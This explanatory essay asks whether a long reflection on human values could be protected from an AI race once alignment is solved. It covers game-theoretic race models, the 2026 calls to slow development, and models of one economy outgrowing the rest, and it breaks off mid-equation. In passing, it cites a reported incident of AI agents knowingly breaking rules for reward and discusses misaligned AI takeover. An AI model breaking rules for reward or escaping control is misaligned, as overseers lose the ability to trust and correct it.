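# Can an AI-assisted long reflection be protected from the race that aligned AI sets off?

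## What is an AI-assisted long reflection, and what would it need protection from?

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity works out what is valuable before it makes major irreversible decisions. The usual example of such a decision is settling other star systems, because a civilisation that launches its probes with a mistaken idea of the good may be unable to call them back. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord gave the idea of a long reflection its present form, MacAskill in interviews in 2018 and Ord in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. In an AI-assisted reflection, advanced AI researches, argues, advises or mediates for the people deliberating.

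Ord makes the reflection the second of three stages in a plan for humanity, which he describes in an interview on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020, *#72*). Humanity first deals with the dangers it already faces and sets up safeguards against later ones, so that no catastrophe can end its prospects. Next comes the reflection, in which it works out what a great future would look like before building one.

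The case for waiting rests on the risk of moral error and the length of the future. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects MacAskill's early statements of it. MacAskill points out that Aristotle was brilliant and morally serious but still defended slavery, because he thought some people could not have good lives without it. People today probably hold views that are just as wrong and feel just as sure of them. Delay also seems to sacrifice little, since 10,000 years of thought would take up only 0.001% of humanity's time if it lasts a billion years.

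That calculation is correct for humanity as a whole, but firms and governments don't make it. They measure delay against what their rivals will gain in the next quarter or decade, and on that scale a delay of 10,000 years is a large loss.

Proposed lengths range from centuries to perhaps a million years. Ord guessed centuries or more in *The Precipice*. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues wrote "perhaps tens of thousands of years" in the research agenda of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute. MacAskill spoke in one 2018 interview of ten billion people debating for 10,000 years, and in another of perhaps a million years. These figures mostly reflect how long a delay would be acceptable given a long future. Nobody reached them by estimating how long it takes to settle a question in ethics, and it is hard to see how anyone could make that estimate.

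More recently, the low end of estimates for how long the reflection would last has dropped. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), an essay by MacAskill, treats the long reflection as one version of something more general, a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. A footnote in the newsletter edition, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, adds that superintelligence (AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) could do so much thinking that the process need not take long in calendar time. The arrangements that protect a reflection might therefore have to hold for a short while or for longer than any state has ever existed, which are very different engineering problems.

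Ord wants ordinary life to continue during the reflection, as it did during the Renaissance, when intellectual projects ran for centuries. The restraint would apply to steps that could lock in large parts of the future. People could take such steps before finishing the whole inquiry, once they had enough confidence in the broad shape of what they were aiming at. He would be cautious about giving the process any formal structure, because a structure can get stuck. He thinks of the reflection as a continuation of the messy work that philosophy, politics, religion and civil society have done for thousands of years. That makes it hard to protect, because the conversation runs through the same media, companies and governments that are competing with one another.

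### What an obedient AI leaves open

An AI system is intent-aligned if it tries to do what its operator wants, whether or not what the operator wants is good. Such a system can still fail through ignorance or misunderstanding. Even if it succeeds, it need not improve the operator's wishes, which the definition takes as given.

MacAskill made a similar distinction in 2018. He separated the control problem, which is how to get AI to do as people direct, from the question of where societies ought to be going. He pictured a world that has solved only the control problem as one where "lapdog AIs" run the economy. If every developer reached that point tomorrow, a drug company's system would design drugs, a defence ministry's would plan campaigns, and a philosophy department's would help with philosophy. Two operators who wanted incompatible things would still have the same quarrel, but both would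 have far better tools.

In 2020 a commenter asked MichaelA what, short of a totalitarian world government, would stop someone from taking a momentous step alone while everyone else was still thinking. MichaelA replied that nobody seemed to have a detailed answer, but took some comfort in the thought that humanity would have to survive its dangerous technologies before reaching a long reflection, and would probably have found some decent answers by then. One might also hope that a civilisation able to build AI safely would have learnt to restrain itself.

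This inference is fairly good for engineered plagues, because surviving them over the long run requires somebody to stop everyone from releasing one. It is much weaker for AI, because if engineers solve intent alignment, humanity could get past the danger of misaligned AI through technical work alone. It would then enter the reflection with immensely powerful tools but without a treaty, inspectors or any practice in restraint.

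### What AI could add to the deliberation

In MacAskill's own proposal, AI systems would do moral philosophy, put arguments to people and perhaps create new experiences that bear on moral questions, including some no human has had. People would keep the judgement of right and wrong, or hand it over gradually across a very long time. He called telling a very clever AI to work out what is right and then do it "quite a reckless thing to do", though he is sympathetic to the view that there are moral truths for such an AI to find. He worried that giving the instruction would immediately close off every other option.

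The reflection would also involve scientific questions. Ord, writing in 2026, wanted it to establish what humanity can physically achieve and the downsides of each route, especially where a route includes irreversible steps. A system that models the consequences of settling a galaxy would help even people who disagree completely about whether to settle it. Mediation may matter as much as discovery. Ord and MacAskill both allow that some moral disagreements might never be resolved, and both would then settle for the best available compromise. MacAskill imagined parts of a future civilisation devoted to art and ordinary flourishing and other parts to pure bliss. Finding a division of that kind acceptable to billions of people is too large a bargaining problem for any human negotiator, but a capable AI might manage it.

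Relying on AI for reflection carries a danger even if every system is obedient. A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a 2026 post discussed below, suggested that moral progress comes from ideas passing through many people with different blind spots, who catch one another's mistakes. A society that leaves most of its thinking to AI may replace those people with a few very prolific sources that tend to say similar things. The same commenter argued that what people read first shapes how they interpret what they read later, so slightly different versions of one procedure can end in strong disagreement. If that is right, whoever sets the reading order has considerable power over the result.

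### Before superintelligence or after it?

For years it was unclear how superintelligence fit into the long reflection. Some readers thought an aligned superintelligence would make the reflection pointless, since it could answer the questions itself. Others thought the reflection was what people would do once they had an aligned superintelligence. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written for many years about AI and the foundations of philosophy, asked Ord about this in the discussion under Dai's own July 2026 post. He wanted to know whether the long reflection was supposed to come before or after superintelligence, or whether Ord had no view.

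Ord answered that he had envisaged the reflection as coming before superintelligence, and that he thought MacAskill had too, partly because humanity does not have to run the risk of building superintelligence. In an ideally managed world, people would instead develop "lots of narrower and safer tools", with Wikipedia, theorem provers and Mathematica as models. The reflection would delay technologies that might threaten humanity's existence until people were sure that the risk was low, found a low-risk version, or learnt that the risk was unavoidable. Ord said the focus is on radical steps, such as superintelligence itself or a dispersal of humanity through the galaxy, and not on banning new technology until the reflection is over. He would ideally give the reflection thousands of years, and he has calculated that humanity could take millions before it lost an appreciable fraction of its future.

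Ord is the authority on what he himself meant, but his account of what MacAskill meant is less convincing. In the 2018 interviews, MacAskill placed the reflection in a world of "far greater technological power than we have now", with vast intelligence available. His interviewer described a sequence in which researchers solve the control problem on the way to general AI, and perhaps superintelligence, and philosophy comes afterwards. MacAskill agreed and added that the million years of philosophy would come then. The 2026 essay is explicitly about society after superintelligence. The two men were probably using one name for somewhat different things.

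The protection needed depends on whether the reflection comes before or after superintelligence. If the reflection comes first, the protection must keep everyone from building superintelligence for thousands of years, even as each improvement in ordinary AI makes it easier to build. If superintelligence comes first, the protection must keep the owners of an obedient superintelligence from using it to get ahead. Ord's narrower tools don't remove the difficulty either. He picks them because they are unlikely to escape human control, but they might still be useful to an ambitious company or an army.

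### Dai's doubt about more time

In *The Long (Self-)Correction*, Dai (2026) argues that humans are themselves unsafe because they are too flawed to build powerful AI, to oversee it or to serve as the model for its values. He proposes a Long Self-Correction, a lengthy process of repairing those flaws that may or may not succeed. He thinks the phrase "long reflection" wrongly suggests that humans have lacked only the time to think, and that things will turn out fine if they get enough of it or have aligned AI do the thinking.

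He lists eight flaws, chosen because they look hard to fix even with AI assistance or enhanced intelligence. People have no workable moral framework, are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, and do not notice how bad they are. They also don't understand what philosophy is well enough to know how to improve at it. Two of the flaws bear directly on competition. First, much of human motivation is a desire for more power and status than others have, and longer discussion can't give that to everyone. Second, people are easily led astray by flattery or plausible philosophical arguments, and an obedient AI could produce any amount of either for anyone who asked.

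Ord agreed with so much of this that he did not consider it a rival proposal. He would endorse both the Long Reflection and the Self-Correction, treating the latter as an account of how people would have to change during the reflection. He was not fully persuaded, and said he did not know how to make the claim that humans are bad at philosophy precise. They disagreed more firmly about safety. Ord would secure the world before starting the reflection. Dai doubts that anyone can secure it until the correction is mostly done, because flawed people may steer the process into a dead end early on or call it off out of overconfidence. Ord replied that he expects such traps to develop slowly enough for people to spot and avoid them.

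His evidence is three thousand years of moral progress, often made by a tiny number of people in hard conditions. Dai bases his own hopes on the same progress, though he calls it mysterious. This history is reasonable evidence, but all of it comes from a world in which no party could multiply its wealth or arms within a few years by switching on more machines. The main question is whether traps would still move slowly in a world where some party could. Another commenter thought Dai should have given priority to a flaw he mentions only in a parenthesis, humanity's poor record at large-scale coordination. On that view, restraint among rivals has to come first, because the correction couldn't happen without it.

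### Three conditions

From here on, "insulation" means arrangements that keep competition from cutting a reflection short, deciding its conclusions or making them impossible to carry out. Insulation would not cure the flaws Dai describes, since people could deliberate free of competition and still reason badly. But without it, even excellent reasoning might have no effect. One can judge any proposed arrangement by three conditions.

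*Nobody is forced to end the reflection early.* Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that it should last "as long as it needs to be". People breach this condition if they stop because they are frightened, even if no one has attacked, but not if they stop because they are satisfied. Suppose two blocs agree to deliberate for fifty years before either sends machines beyond the solar system. In the ninth year, one learns that the other's automated industry is doubling every twelve months. Its ministers would prefer to keep deliberating, but they launch because they expect that their preferences will no longer matter by the twelfth year.

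*The conclusions do not depend on who is winning.* Ord's standard in the same interview was a consensus that people in a thousand years would still accept, as opposed to a truce that reflects "the current levels of power today". A rough test is to imagine the leader and the laggard trading places and ask whether the outcome would change. Suppose an assembly deliberates for its full term under no threat, but one company has grown so rich that a third of the member countries live on its dividends. After sincere argument, the assembly concludes that very large private holdings in space are just. If a rival that favored common ownership had pulled ahead instead, the assembly would have concluded the opposite.

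*The conclusions can still be carried out when the reflection ends.* MacAskill consistently advised keeping as many options open as possible. Suppose that in the twentieth year of the reflection, mining firms send self-copying machines towards the nearby stars, which no rule forbids. If everyone freely agrees after sixty years to leave those stars untouched, the agreement can't be carried out, because nothing launched then can overtake the machines.

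An arrangement can meet one condition by breaking another. A world authority strong enough to stop every early launch might satisfy the first and third conditions, but whoever ran it would be the winner the second is supposed to guard against. According to *Long reflection*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, Felix Stocker and the economist Robin Hanson have raised a related objection, that making the world safe enough to reflect would itself require irreversible decisions of the kind the reflection is supposed to settle. Other proposals would let AI delegates go on competing while people deliberate separately.

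In 2020, interviewers asked Ord what was most likely to prevent a reasonable reflection, and suggested market competition and intractable disagreement. He said both worried him, but spoke almost entirely about disagreement. He added that hardly anyone was fighting over the ideal future yet, and that the fight might turn fierce once people realised they could bring one about. Before then, he expected at least a while of relative quiet in which careful people could talk.

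## Why might solving alignment increase the pressure to deploy?

The quiet that Ord hoped for may depend partly on governments' fear of losing control of AI. A government that thinks an advanced system might escape its control has a selfish reason not to switch it on, even if it has no interest in moral philosophy. Solving intent alignment would remove that reason. The gains from moving first would remain, and would probably grow, because a government could trust an obedient system with more of its economy and army. Solving alignment could therefore make a long reflection harder to sustain, even though it would make every system safer.

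### A game with two blocs

Suppose two blocs, each a state or group of states that competes as one party, have AI that could transform their economies. Each must choose whether to deploy it at full scale now or wait while people deliberate. If both wait, each gets 10. If only one deploys, it gets 30 and the other loses 20. If both deploy, they cancel out most of each other's advantage and each gets 5. Any deployment also has a probability p of causing a disaster, in which case each bloc loses 100 instead of receiving those payoffs.

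The expected payoff from deploying against a rival that waits is then 30(1 − p) − 100p, or 30 − 130p. The other expected payoffs follow in the same way.

| What one bloc can expect | No danger | p = 0.2 | p = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both wait | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| It deploys, the rival waits | 30 | 4 | 27.4 |
| It waits, the rival deploys | −20 | −36 | −21.6 |
| Both deploy | 5 | −16 | 2.9 |

At a danger of p = 0.2, a bloc that breaks a shared wait expects 4 instead of 10, so neither has a reason to break it. At p = 0.02, a bloc that breaks the wait expects 27.4, and deploying is best whatever the other does. Both therefore deploy and end up with 2.9 each, less than the 10 they got by waiting when AI was ten times more dangerous. Breaking the wait becomes the better choice once its expected value, 30 − 130p, exceeds 10, which happens when p falls below about 0.15. The blocs are then in a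 prisoner's dilemma, where each party's best choice leads to a result that both like less than one they could have had.

Even at p = 0.2, fear alone doesn't prevent a race. A bloc that expects its rival to deploy gets −36 by waiting and −16 by deploying too, so it deploys. Waiting makes sense only for a bloc that is at least 77% sure its rival will also wait. At p = 0.5, being 22% sure is enough. As engineers reduce the danger, the blocs therefore need more trust in each other to hold back, until at p = 0.15 no amount is enough. This worry applies only if fear is actually holding the blocs back. If they never trusted each other enough to wait, they were going to race anyway, and alignment helps them a great deal, since racing gives each of them 2.9 at p = 0.02 instead of −16 at p = 0.2.

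The game behind *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) has a similar pattern. When developers must be either always safe or always unsafe, unsafe play is the only equilibrium (a set of choices that nobody gains by changing alone) if the maximum risk is below about 0.515. Safe and unsafe play are both equilibria from there up to about 0.921, and above that only safe play is. These thresholds are much higher than the two-bloc game's 0.15 because a disaster in this game only wipes out the unsafe player's own winnings. If a disaster in the two-bloc game did only that to a sole deployer, the switch would move to 0.67.

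In the two-bloc game, waiting is never the only stable outcome, because a second deployment adds no further danger. If each deployment carried a separate risk, then once p passed about 0.24, each bloc would do best to wait whatever its rival did.

### Changing the assumptions

Whether the blocs deploy depends heavily on how bad the disaster would be. If the loss were 1,000 instead of 100, they would switch from waiting to deploying at p = 0.019, so a 2% danger would still just hold them back. People who think the disaster means human extinction, and who care about it in proportion, would want extremely good evidence of alignment before deploying. Even with a loss of 100, a bloc would go on waiting at p = 0.02, as long as its rival did, if it valued a shared reflection at more than 27.4, which is almost as much as it values winning outright.

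Perhaps the gains from AI will be so large that a rival's share hardly matters. Suppose a bloc that waits while its rival deploys still gets 28 points, because cheap energy and medicine reach it anyway. Each bloc gets 29 if both deploy, and also if both wait, because the gains will still be available when the reflection ends. Deploying against a waiting rival then gains a bloc at most one point, and a danger of less than 1% cancels that gain. Even with no danger, a modest trade penalty would probably keep both blocs waiting.

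Abundance could relieve the pressure to deploy if blocs want to be rich, but not if each wants to be ahead of the other, since only one can be. Dai's list of human flaws suggests they might want to be ahead. Wealth also wouldn't reassure a bloc that expected its richer rival to be able to disarm it.

Repeated play also makes waiting easier to sustain. Suppose the blocs face the same choice every year, and treat the expected payoffs as annual income. Each promises to wait for as long as the other has waited, and to deploy permanently after any breach. At p = 0.02, a bloc that breaches gains 17.4 in the first year and loses 7.1 in every later year, compared with waiting. Both will keep waiting if each values next year's payoff at 71% or more of this year's. A government that discounts the future at 3% a year would meet that condition even if its rival took a decade to respond.

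The threat of retaliation works only if the rival can still carry it out. Suppose each bloc values next year's payoffs at 95% of this year's, and there is some chance that a one-year head start makes the leader's advantage permanent. If that chance is much above one in four, the threat no longer deters anyone. Repeated dealings keep the peace between rivals who expect to remain near equals, and advanced AI might end that expectation.

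### When safety is the only reason to wait

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyses a richer game in which two firms adjust their speed continuously between zero and one. A safety threshold, such as the state of alignment research, rises at a fixed speed g. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. A firm's capability raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's capability lowers them at a smaller rate β. "Pacing" means keeping level with the safety threshold.

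The outcome depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of disaster that would give racing from the threshold the same value as it actually has. If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), two firms that start level at the threshold can't sustain pacing. Between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable. Above (1 − g)α, pacing remains stable but all-out racing doesn't. With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.

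In the low-risk range, threats of retaliation don't help either. Because α is larger than β, both firms earn more when both advance, so if there is little danger they would rather race together than pace together, and a threat to race deters neither of them. In the two-bloc game the threat still deters, because mutual deployment yields only half the payoff of waiting even when AI is perfectly safe. The two games differ in whether waiting has any value apart from the safety it provides. It may have no such value for two firms selling AI, but the case for a long reflection is that it does for humanity.

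Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain, because a firm that stays at the threshold gives up less growth. This seems to count against the worry about alignment, but pacing at g = 0.9 still means advancing at nine-tenths of top speed. Under their pacing strategy, when both firms are below the threshold, they race until they reach it. If alignment research got far ahead of capabilities, both firms would advance safely at full speed, which would not give people fifty years to think.

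Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives rough estimates of how laboratories respond to better safety research. In the model, three laboratories compete for a commercial prize during a takeoff period, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the baseline, which takes its main figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the laboratories put half their computing power into capability research. They complete the takeoff in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI.

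Gan then assumes that safety research becomes 25% more productive. If the laboratories kept racing at the same speed, the risk would fall to 63%. Instead, they raise capability research from 50% to 61% of their computing power, and the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements he tries, faster racing cancels between 26% and 34% of the safety gain, so the improvements still reduce the risk in the model. Gan calculated these figures from assumed inputs, and nobody has measured how actual companies respond.

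A rule that set one speed for all three laboratories would stretch the takeoff period to 69 months, but it would loosen as safety improved, allowing 0.22% of computing power for capability research instead of 0.06%. The rule maximises the laboratories' joint payoff, and it slows them only because of the danger. With no hazard at all, another month of waiting would have no value, so the rule would let everyone go as fast as possible. Cooperation among companies therefore doesn't guarantee time to reflect unless somebody with a say in the rule wants that time.

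### How carefully to race, and whether to race at all

In an older model, solving alignment does not increase the pressure to deploy. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e measures the enmity between teams.

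If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, each team chooses a safety level of s = μ/(en), or full safety if that figure is above 1. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. Halving the enmity in the two-team case reduces the chance to zero, because winning is no longer worth the risk of reducing safety.

In many of their cases, more information raises the risk of disaster. If the two fully hostile teams know each other's capabilities, the risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows its rival is close behind has more reason to skimp on safety. Fudenberg and Koh, by contrast, find that hidden progress makes pacing harder, because a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. The results differ because Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond to what they see, while the teams in the older model choose only once,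 so openness probably helps only where someone can act on what it reveals.

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, solving alignment would mean that full safety cost no speed. Every team would choose it, the most capable team would win, and no disaster would follow. But these teams choose only how carefully to build, and they cannot choose to wait. The two-bloc game leaves out carelessness and lets each bloc choose whether to deploy at all, so the two models don't contradict each other. Solving alignment could end the corner-cutting and also trigger deployment soon afterwards. The remedies that Armstrong and colleagues suggest, such as building trust, agreeing on common aims and merging teams, would still be useful after alignment is solved because they reduce the wish to beat the other side.

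### Which arguments against racing survive?

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that racing is in nobody's interest, including the likely winner's. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as good as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. The paper starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which two parties get 3 each if neither races and 2 each if both do, while a lone racer gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. It then lowers the payoff for mutual racing to 1, because of the catastrophes it might cause, and the payoff for racing alone to 3, because being first may not bring a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate the world. It raises the payoff for mutual restraint to 5 because cooperation reduces the risks. With these payoffs, restraint is best for any party that trusts the other to hold back, as in the two-bloc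 game at p = 0.2.

They warn readers to look only at the order of the numbers, but the order is enough to show which changes matter. Lowering mutual racing from 2 to 1 changes nobody's choice, since 1 is still better than 0. The argument therefore rests on the other two changes, and solving alignment would weaken both. It would remove one of their reasons for doubting that a winner could dominate, which is that a very fast burst of AI progress might leave no human in control. Their other reasons would remain: rivals could steal the leading model or sabotage its data centres, and a small lead may not be enough. Avoiding misaligned AI was also part of the value of cooperation, though the tables don't show how large a part.

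Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five catastrophic risks and point out that alignment alone addresses only one of them, a takeover by misaligned AI. The others are misuse of aligned AI by whoever controls it, preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual handover of power to systems that each follow their instructions. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks alignment makes the future safe, but a weaker reason to expect restraint, because a risk restrains a racer only if the racer expects to suffer from it.

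Misuse fails that test because its victims are mostly the losers, and a would-be winner may regard the power to dominate others as the prize. The two philosophers allow that learning that misaligned takeover is unrealistic could make misuse more likely. A gradual handover would eventually hurt everyone, but no party can prevent it by holding back alone. War and collapse, however, would hurt the racer too. In the two-bloc game, fear of them could replace fear of misalignment if their combined danger were above 15%.

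Their argument from the slowness of social change still holds if alignment is solved. Laws, public deliberation and cultural adjustment take time, and AI can't speed them up at will. Racing also encourages secrecy, which deprives the public of the information it needs to deliberate. In a footnote they add that reckless development could lock in certain values and leave the world permanently worse than it might have been, even without a catastrophe. This is very close to the case for a long reflection. Its weakness is that humanity would bear the harm over centuries, while whoever races would benefit within a few years.

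In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) address much of their case to the United States. They warn that it could lose the race, start a war, or lose control of AI, and they think loss of control could be by far the worst. Solving alignment removes that danger. The risks of war and of losing the race remain, but a government can easily take the risk of losing as a reason to speed up.

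They also recommend that states share what they learn about alignment, as the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. No state benefits if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. This is sensible advice if a race is coming anyway. But if fear keeps both blocs waiting, sharing the solution lowers the danger for both and could end the wait. Somebody who puts survival first would still share it, and I think most people would agree, but sharing might leave less time for the reflection.

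Complacency could do more harm than sharing. Rendall and colleagues fear that apparent success with alignment would make governments and companies complacent, much as decades without nuclear war have made deterrence look permanent. Blocs decide whether to deploy based on how dangerous they believe it is. If both believed the danger, p, was 0.02 when it was really 0.2, both would deploy, each anticipating an expected payoff of 2.9 when the true figure was −16.

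Alignment might also make superintelligence look more valuable. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently racing to build it, and they suspect that policymakers will dismiss the idea as science fiction until they see concrete evidence. A working, obedient superintelligence would provide that evidence, and a government that had ignored the race might then join it, having learnt at the same time that the technology was valuable and safe.

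A large lead might ease the pressure to deploy. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay urged the United States to stay ahead of China, argued that a healthy lead gives the leader time to work on safety. Once alignment was solved, the leader could use that time for reflection. Rendall and colleagues object that his plan assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would treat a safety regime as an important goal. The second objection is stronger for reflection, because a government has much less to gain from reflection than from protection against its own machines.

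### The calls to slow down in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. As Fudenberg and Koh describe it, the signatories urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support.

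Amodei's reason for delay is that safety research and institutions need time to catch up. Once alignment is solved, safety research no longer needs that time. Institutions also need much less of it if their task is to test and contain dangerous systems, but not if it is to decide who should control AI and what it should be for. Even then, "catching up" suggests a delay that ends when regulators are ready, which could be long before anyone has worked out what is valuable.

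The employees' statement may be more useful to a long reflection, whatever its signatories intended. Tools that let rivals check one another's pace would work just as well for people who wanted time to think as for people who feared danger. Danger was certainly a concern that summer. Rendall and colleagues cite August reports of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and the company Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward.

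Competition makes even safety commitments hard to keep. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum mention OpenAI's promise to give 20% of its secured computing power to a superintelligence alignment team. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024, and the press reported that it had not kept the promise. In Gan's model, a voluntary pledge to adopt the coordinated speed would not hold, because each laboratory would gain by speeding up again. The White House accord that six companies signed in September 2026 provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed, so a company with perfectly aligned AI could pass every audit and go as fast as it liked.

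Solving alignment would change little for those who already want to race. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", which he made while the danger of misalignment was still unresolved. A solution would change more for cautious executives and officials, who could no longer cite that danger when investors or ministers told them to hurry. If a company held back a system it knew to be safe and accepted the losses, that would be good evidence that restraint can continue after the fear of misalignment is gone. The 2026 calls for restraint can't provide that evidence because they came before anyone had solved alignment.

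## How large an economic lead could early users gain, and would it last?

An abstainer is a party that holds back from using advanced AI for advantage while the reflection lasts. It gives up growth, and the loss compounds. Suppose two blocs start with equal economies. One deploys AI everywhere and grows 30% a year, while the other abstains and grows 3%. The ratio between their economies doubles roughly every three years, so the deployer's economy is about 10 times as large after 10 years and about 340 times as large after 25.

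The 30% growth rate is at the optimistic end of the forecasts. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) compares Aschenbrenner's suggestion that growth could reach that rate or higher by the end of the decade with a study by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects only a modest boost.

At 3% a year, the abstainer still becomes a third richer in 10 years and twice as rich in 25. If it starts deploying AI in year 10 and then grows at 30% too, it will reach each level of wealth about nine years after the deployer did. But the deployer will stay 10 times larger as long as both grow at the same rate. A bloc that only wanted to be rich might accept the nine-year delay, but one that feared its rival would worry about remaining a tenth of its size.

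### When larger economies grow faster

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that growth would become superexponential after AGI, meaning that the growth rate itself would keep rising. A country today can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers. With AGI and capable robots, it could use that output to build AI systems and robots that do the work, and they would produce the output needed to build more.

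Davidson illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output and k sets the strength of the feedback. The growth rate is k times current output, so an economy twice as large grows twice as fast. If k = 0.02 and two economies start with outputs of 1 and 0.5, the larger begins by growing 2% a year and the smaller 1%. The larger economy's output is at first twice the smaller's, then 6 times by year 40 and 26 times by year 48. By then the larger economy is growing 50% a year and the smaller still less than 2%. In year 50 the equation gives the larger economy infinite output, so it can only describe the period before physical limits slow growth.

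The gap also widens if both countries follow the same growth path and one is further along it. At today's growth of about 3% a year, a country 50% richer than another is about 14 years ahead. If output eventually doubles every two years, a 14-year lead is seven doublings, so the leader's output would be 128 times as large. The leader need not attack anyone or break any international norm, so Davidson treats growth as a separate route to a decisive strategic advantage.

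### Could rivals keep up?

One of the four objections Davidson considers is that countries trade, so each country's growth depends partly on what its partners produce. The United States accounts for about a quarter of world output. If it cut itself off, other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. A would-be leader therefore needs more than half of world output, alone or with partners. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share by itself. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold between 1500 and 1900, and if American output rose eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would be about 70%. This comparison is generous, because Britain started from 1% and took four centuries. His case for an alliance is stronger, because the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

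A second objection is that no country is self-sufficient. The steps in making advanced chips are spread across many countries, and an isolated United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about the machines that print them. Davidson imagines a sudden break that cuts everyone's output by two thirds. The leader would keep its share of world output, and it could use the threat of a break to get better terms, or separate from its partners gradually. He thinks a leader might accept the loss because rapid growth would soon make it up, but growth would have to be rapid already. An economy that doubles every year recovers from such a loss in about 19 months, while one growing 30% a year takes more than four years and one growing 3% a year takes 37.

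Davidson takes technology diffusion most seriously. Followers can copy technologies that a leader has to discover, which is how Japan and China grew faster than the United States for long stretches of the 20th century. The developers of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 copied and improved on American training techniques. He thinks even the graph OpenAI published when it announced its reasoning model o1 made similar systems much easier to reproduce. Customers can also learn from a robot by taking it apart.

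To stop AI's economic benefits from spreading to other countries, a government would have to prevent its own companies from selling AI abroad. AI that does mental work is most valuable in combination with factories, workers and raw materials, and most of those are in other countries. Davidson gives the example of American AI showing German workers how to build better robots in German factories, which would leave Germany with the robots. Banning such sales would make the United States poorer for a while but give it a larger share of the world economy later. He can imagine a small group trying this after seizing power, or a US-led alliance extending its export controls on AI chips to keep authoritarian states behind. He concludes that a leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to block diffusion, and he doesn't know whether any country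 will make that effort.

The last objection is that leaving others behind sets a precedent. If 51 of 100 equally rich people can trade among themselves and leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 can later do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresee this might choose not to start. Davidson doubts that this risk would deter a single country, whose government can prevent a split, or an alliance held together by a shared ideology.

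Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, replied in the comments that diffusion would be too slow to help. Leaks, spying and reverse engineering happen at human speed. If the leader's technology advances 100 times faster than technology does now, a rival that takes a year to copy a product will finish with something that is a century out of date at today's pace of progress. Kokotajlo also expects fewer leaks, because AI systems would hold the secrets instead of people.

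Davidson answered that the followers would have AI too, which should speed up copying as much as invention. Kokotajlo thought that followers six months behind would still have far weaker systems during a burst of AI progress. Davidson accepted that this was plausible, but expected them to get equally good AI once the burst ended, perhaps with years of industrial growth still to come. They mainly disagreed about how soon followers would have comparable AI. An abstainer does badly on either view. It copies at human speed if it refuses to use advanced AI even for copying, and if it makes an exception for copying, its rivals may reasonably question whether it is still abstaining.

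A single company might also outgrow the rest of the world, though Davidson thinks this unlikely. He imagines a company with a monopoly on frontier AI, $1 trillion of machinery and nine months before its rivals catch up. If the machinery doubled every month, the company would end with $512 trillion, compared with about $400 trillion for everyone else. He first estimated a doubling time of about one year, which would leave the company with less than $2 trillion. He now finds much faster doubling more plausible than he did then.

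### RAND's model of a widening gap

Davidson's equation treats a whole economy as one number. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research organisation RAND, separates the sources of a lead. His model tracks the gaps between a leader and a follower in the quality of their AI, how widely they deploy it, the hardware they have to run it and the other capital they own. Each gap is the logarithm of a ratio, so zero means the two are equal. The income gap is 0.3 times the capital gap plus 0.7 times the sum of the quality and deployment gaps.

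Copying, saturated markets and investment by the follower all tend to close these gaps, but feedback can widen them. Better AI may help its owner build still better AI. It also encourages wider use, which may produce experience that improves the AI further. Higher income pays for hardware, which allows more use and more learning. If feedback is stronger than the forces closing the gaps, the leader has what Sytsma calls a decisive economic advantage, a state of competition in which an early lead keeps widening until the follower can no longer contest it.

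The simplest case has plentiful hardware and capital that adjusts quickly. Let x be the quality gap and z the deployment gap. Once the leader's head start is over, they change at these rates:

dx/dt = βz − px

dz/dt = ρx − qz

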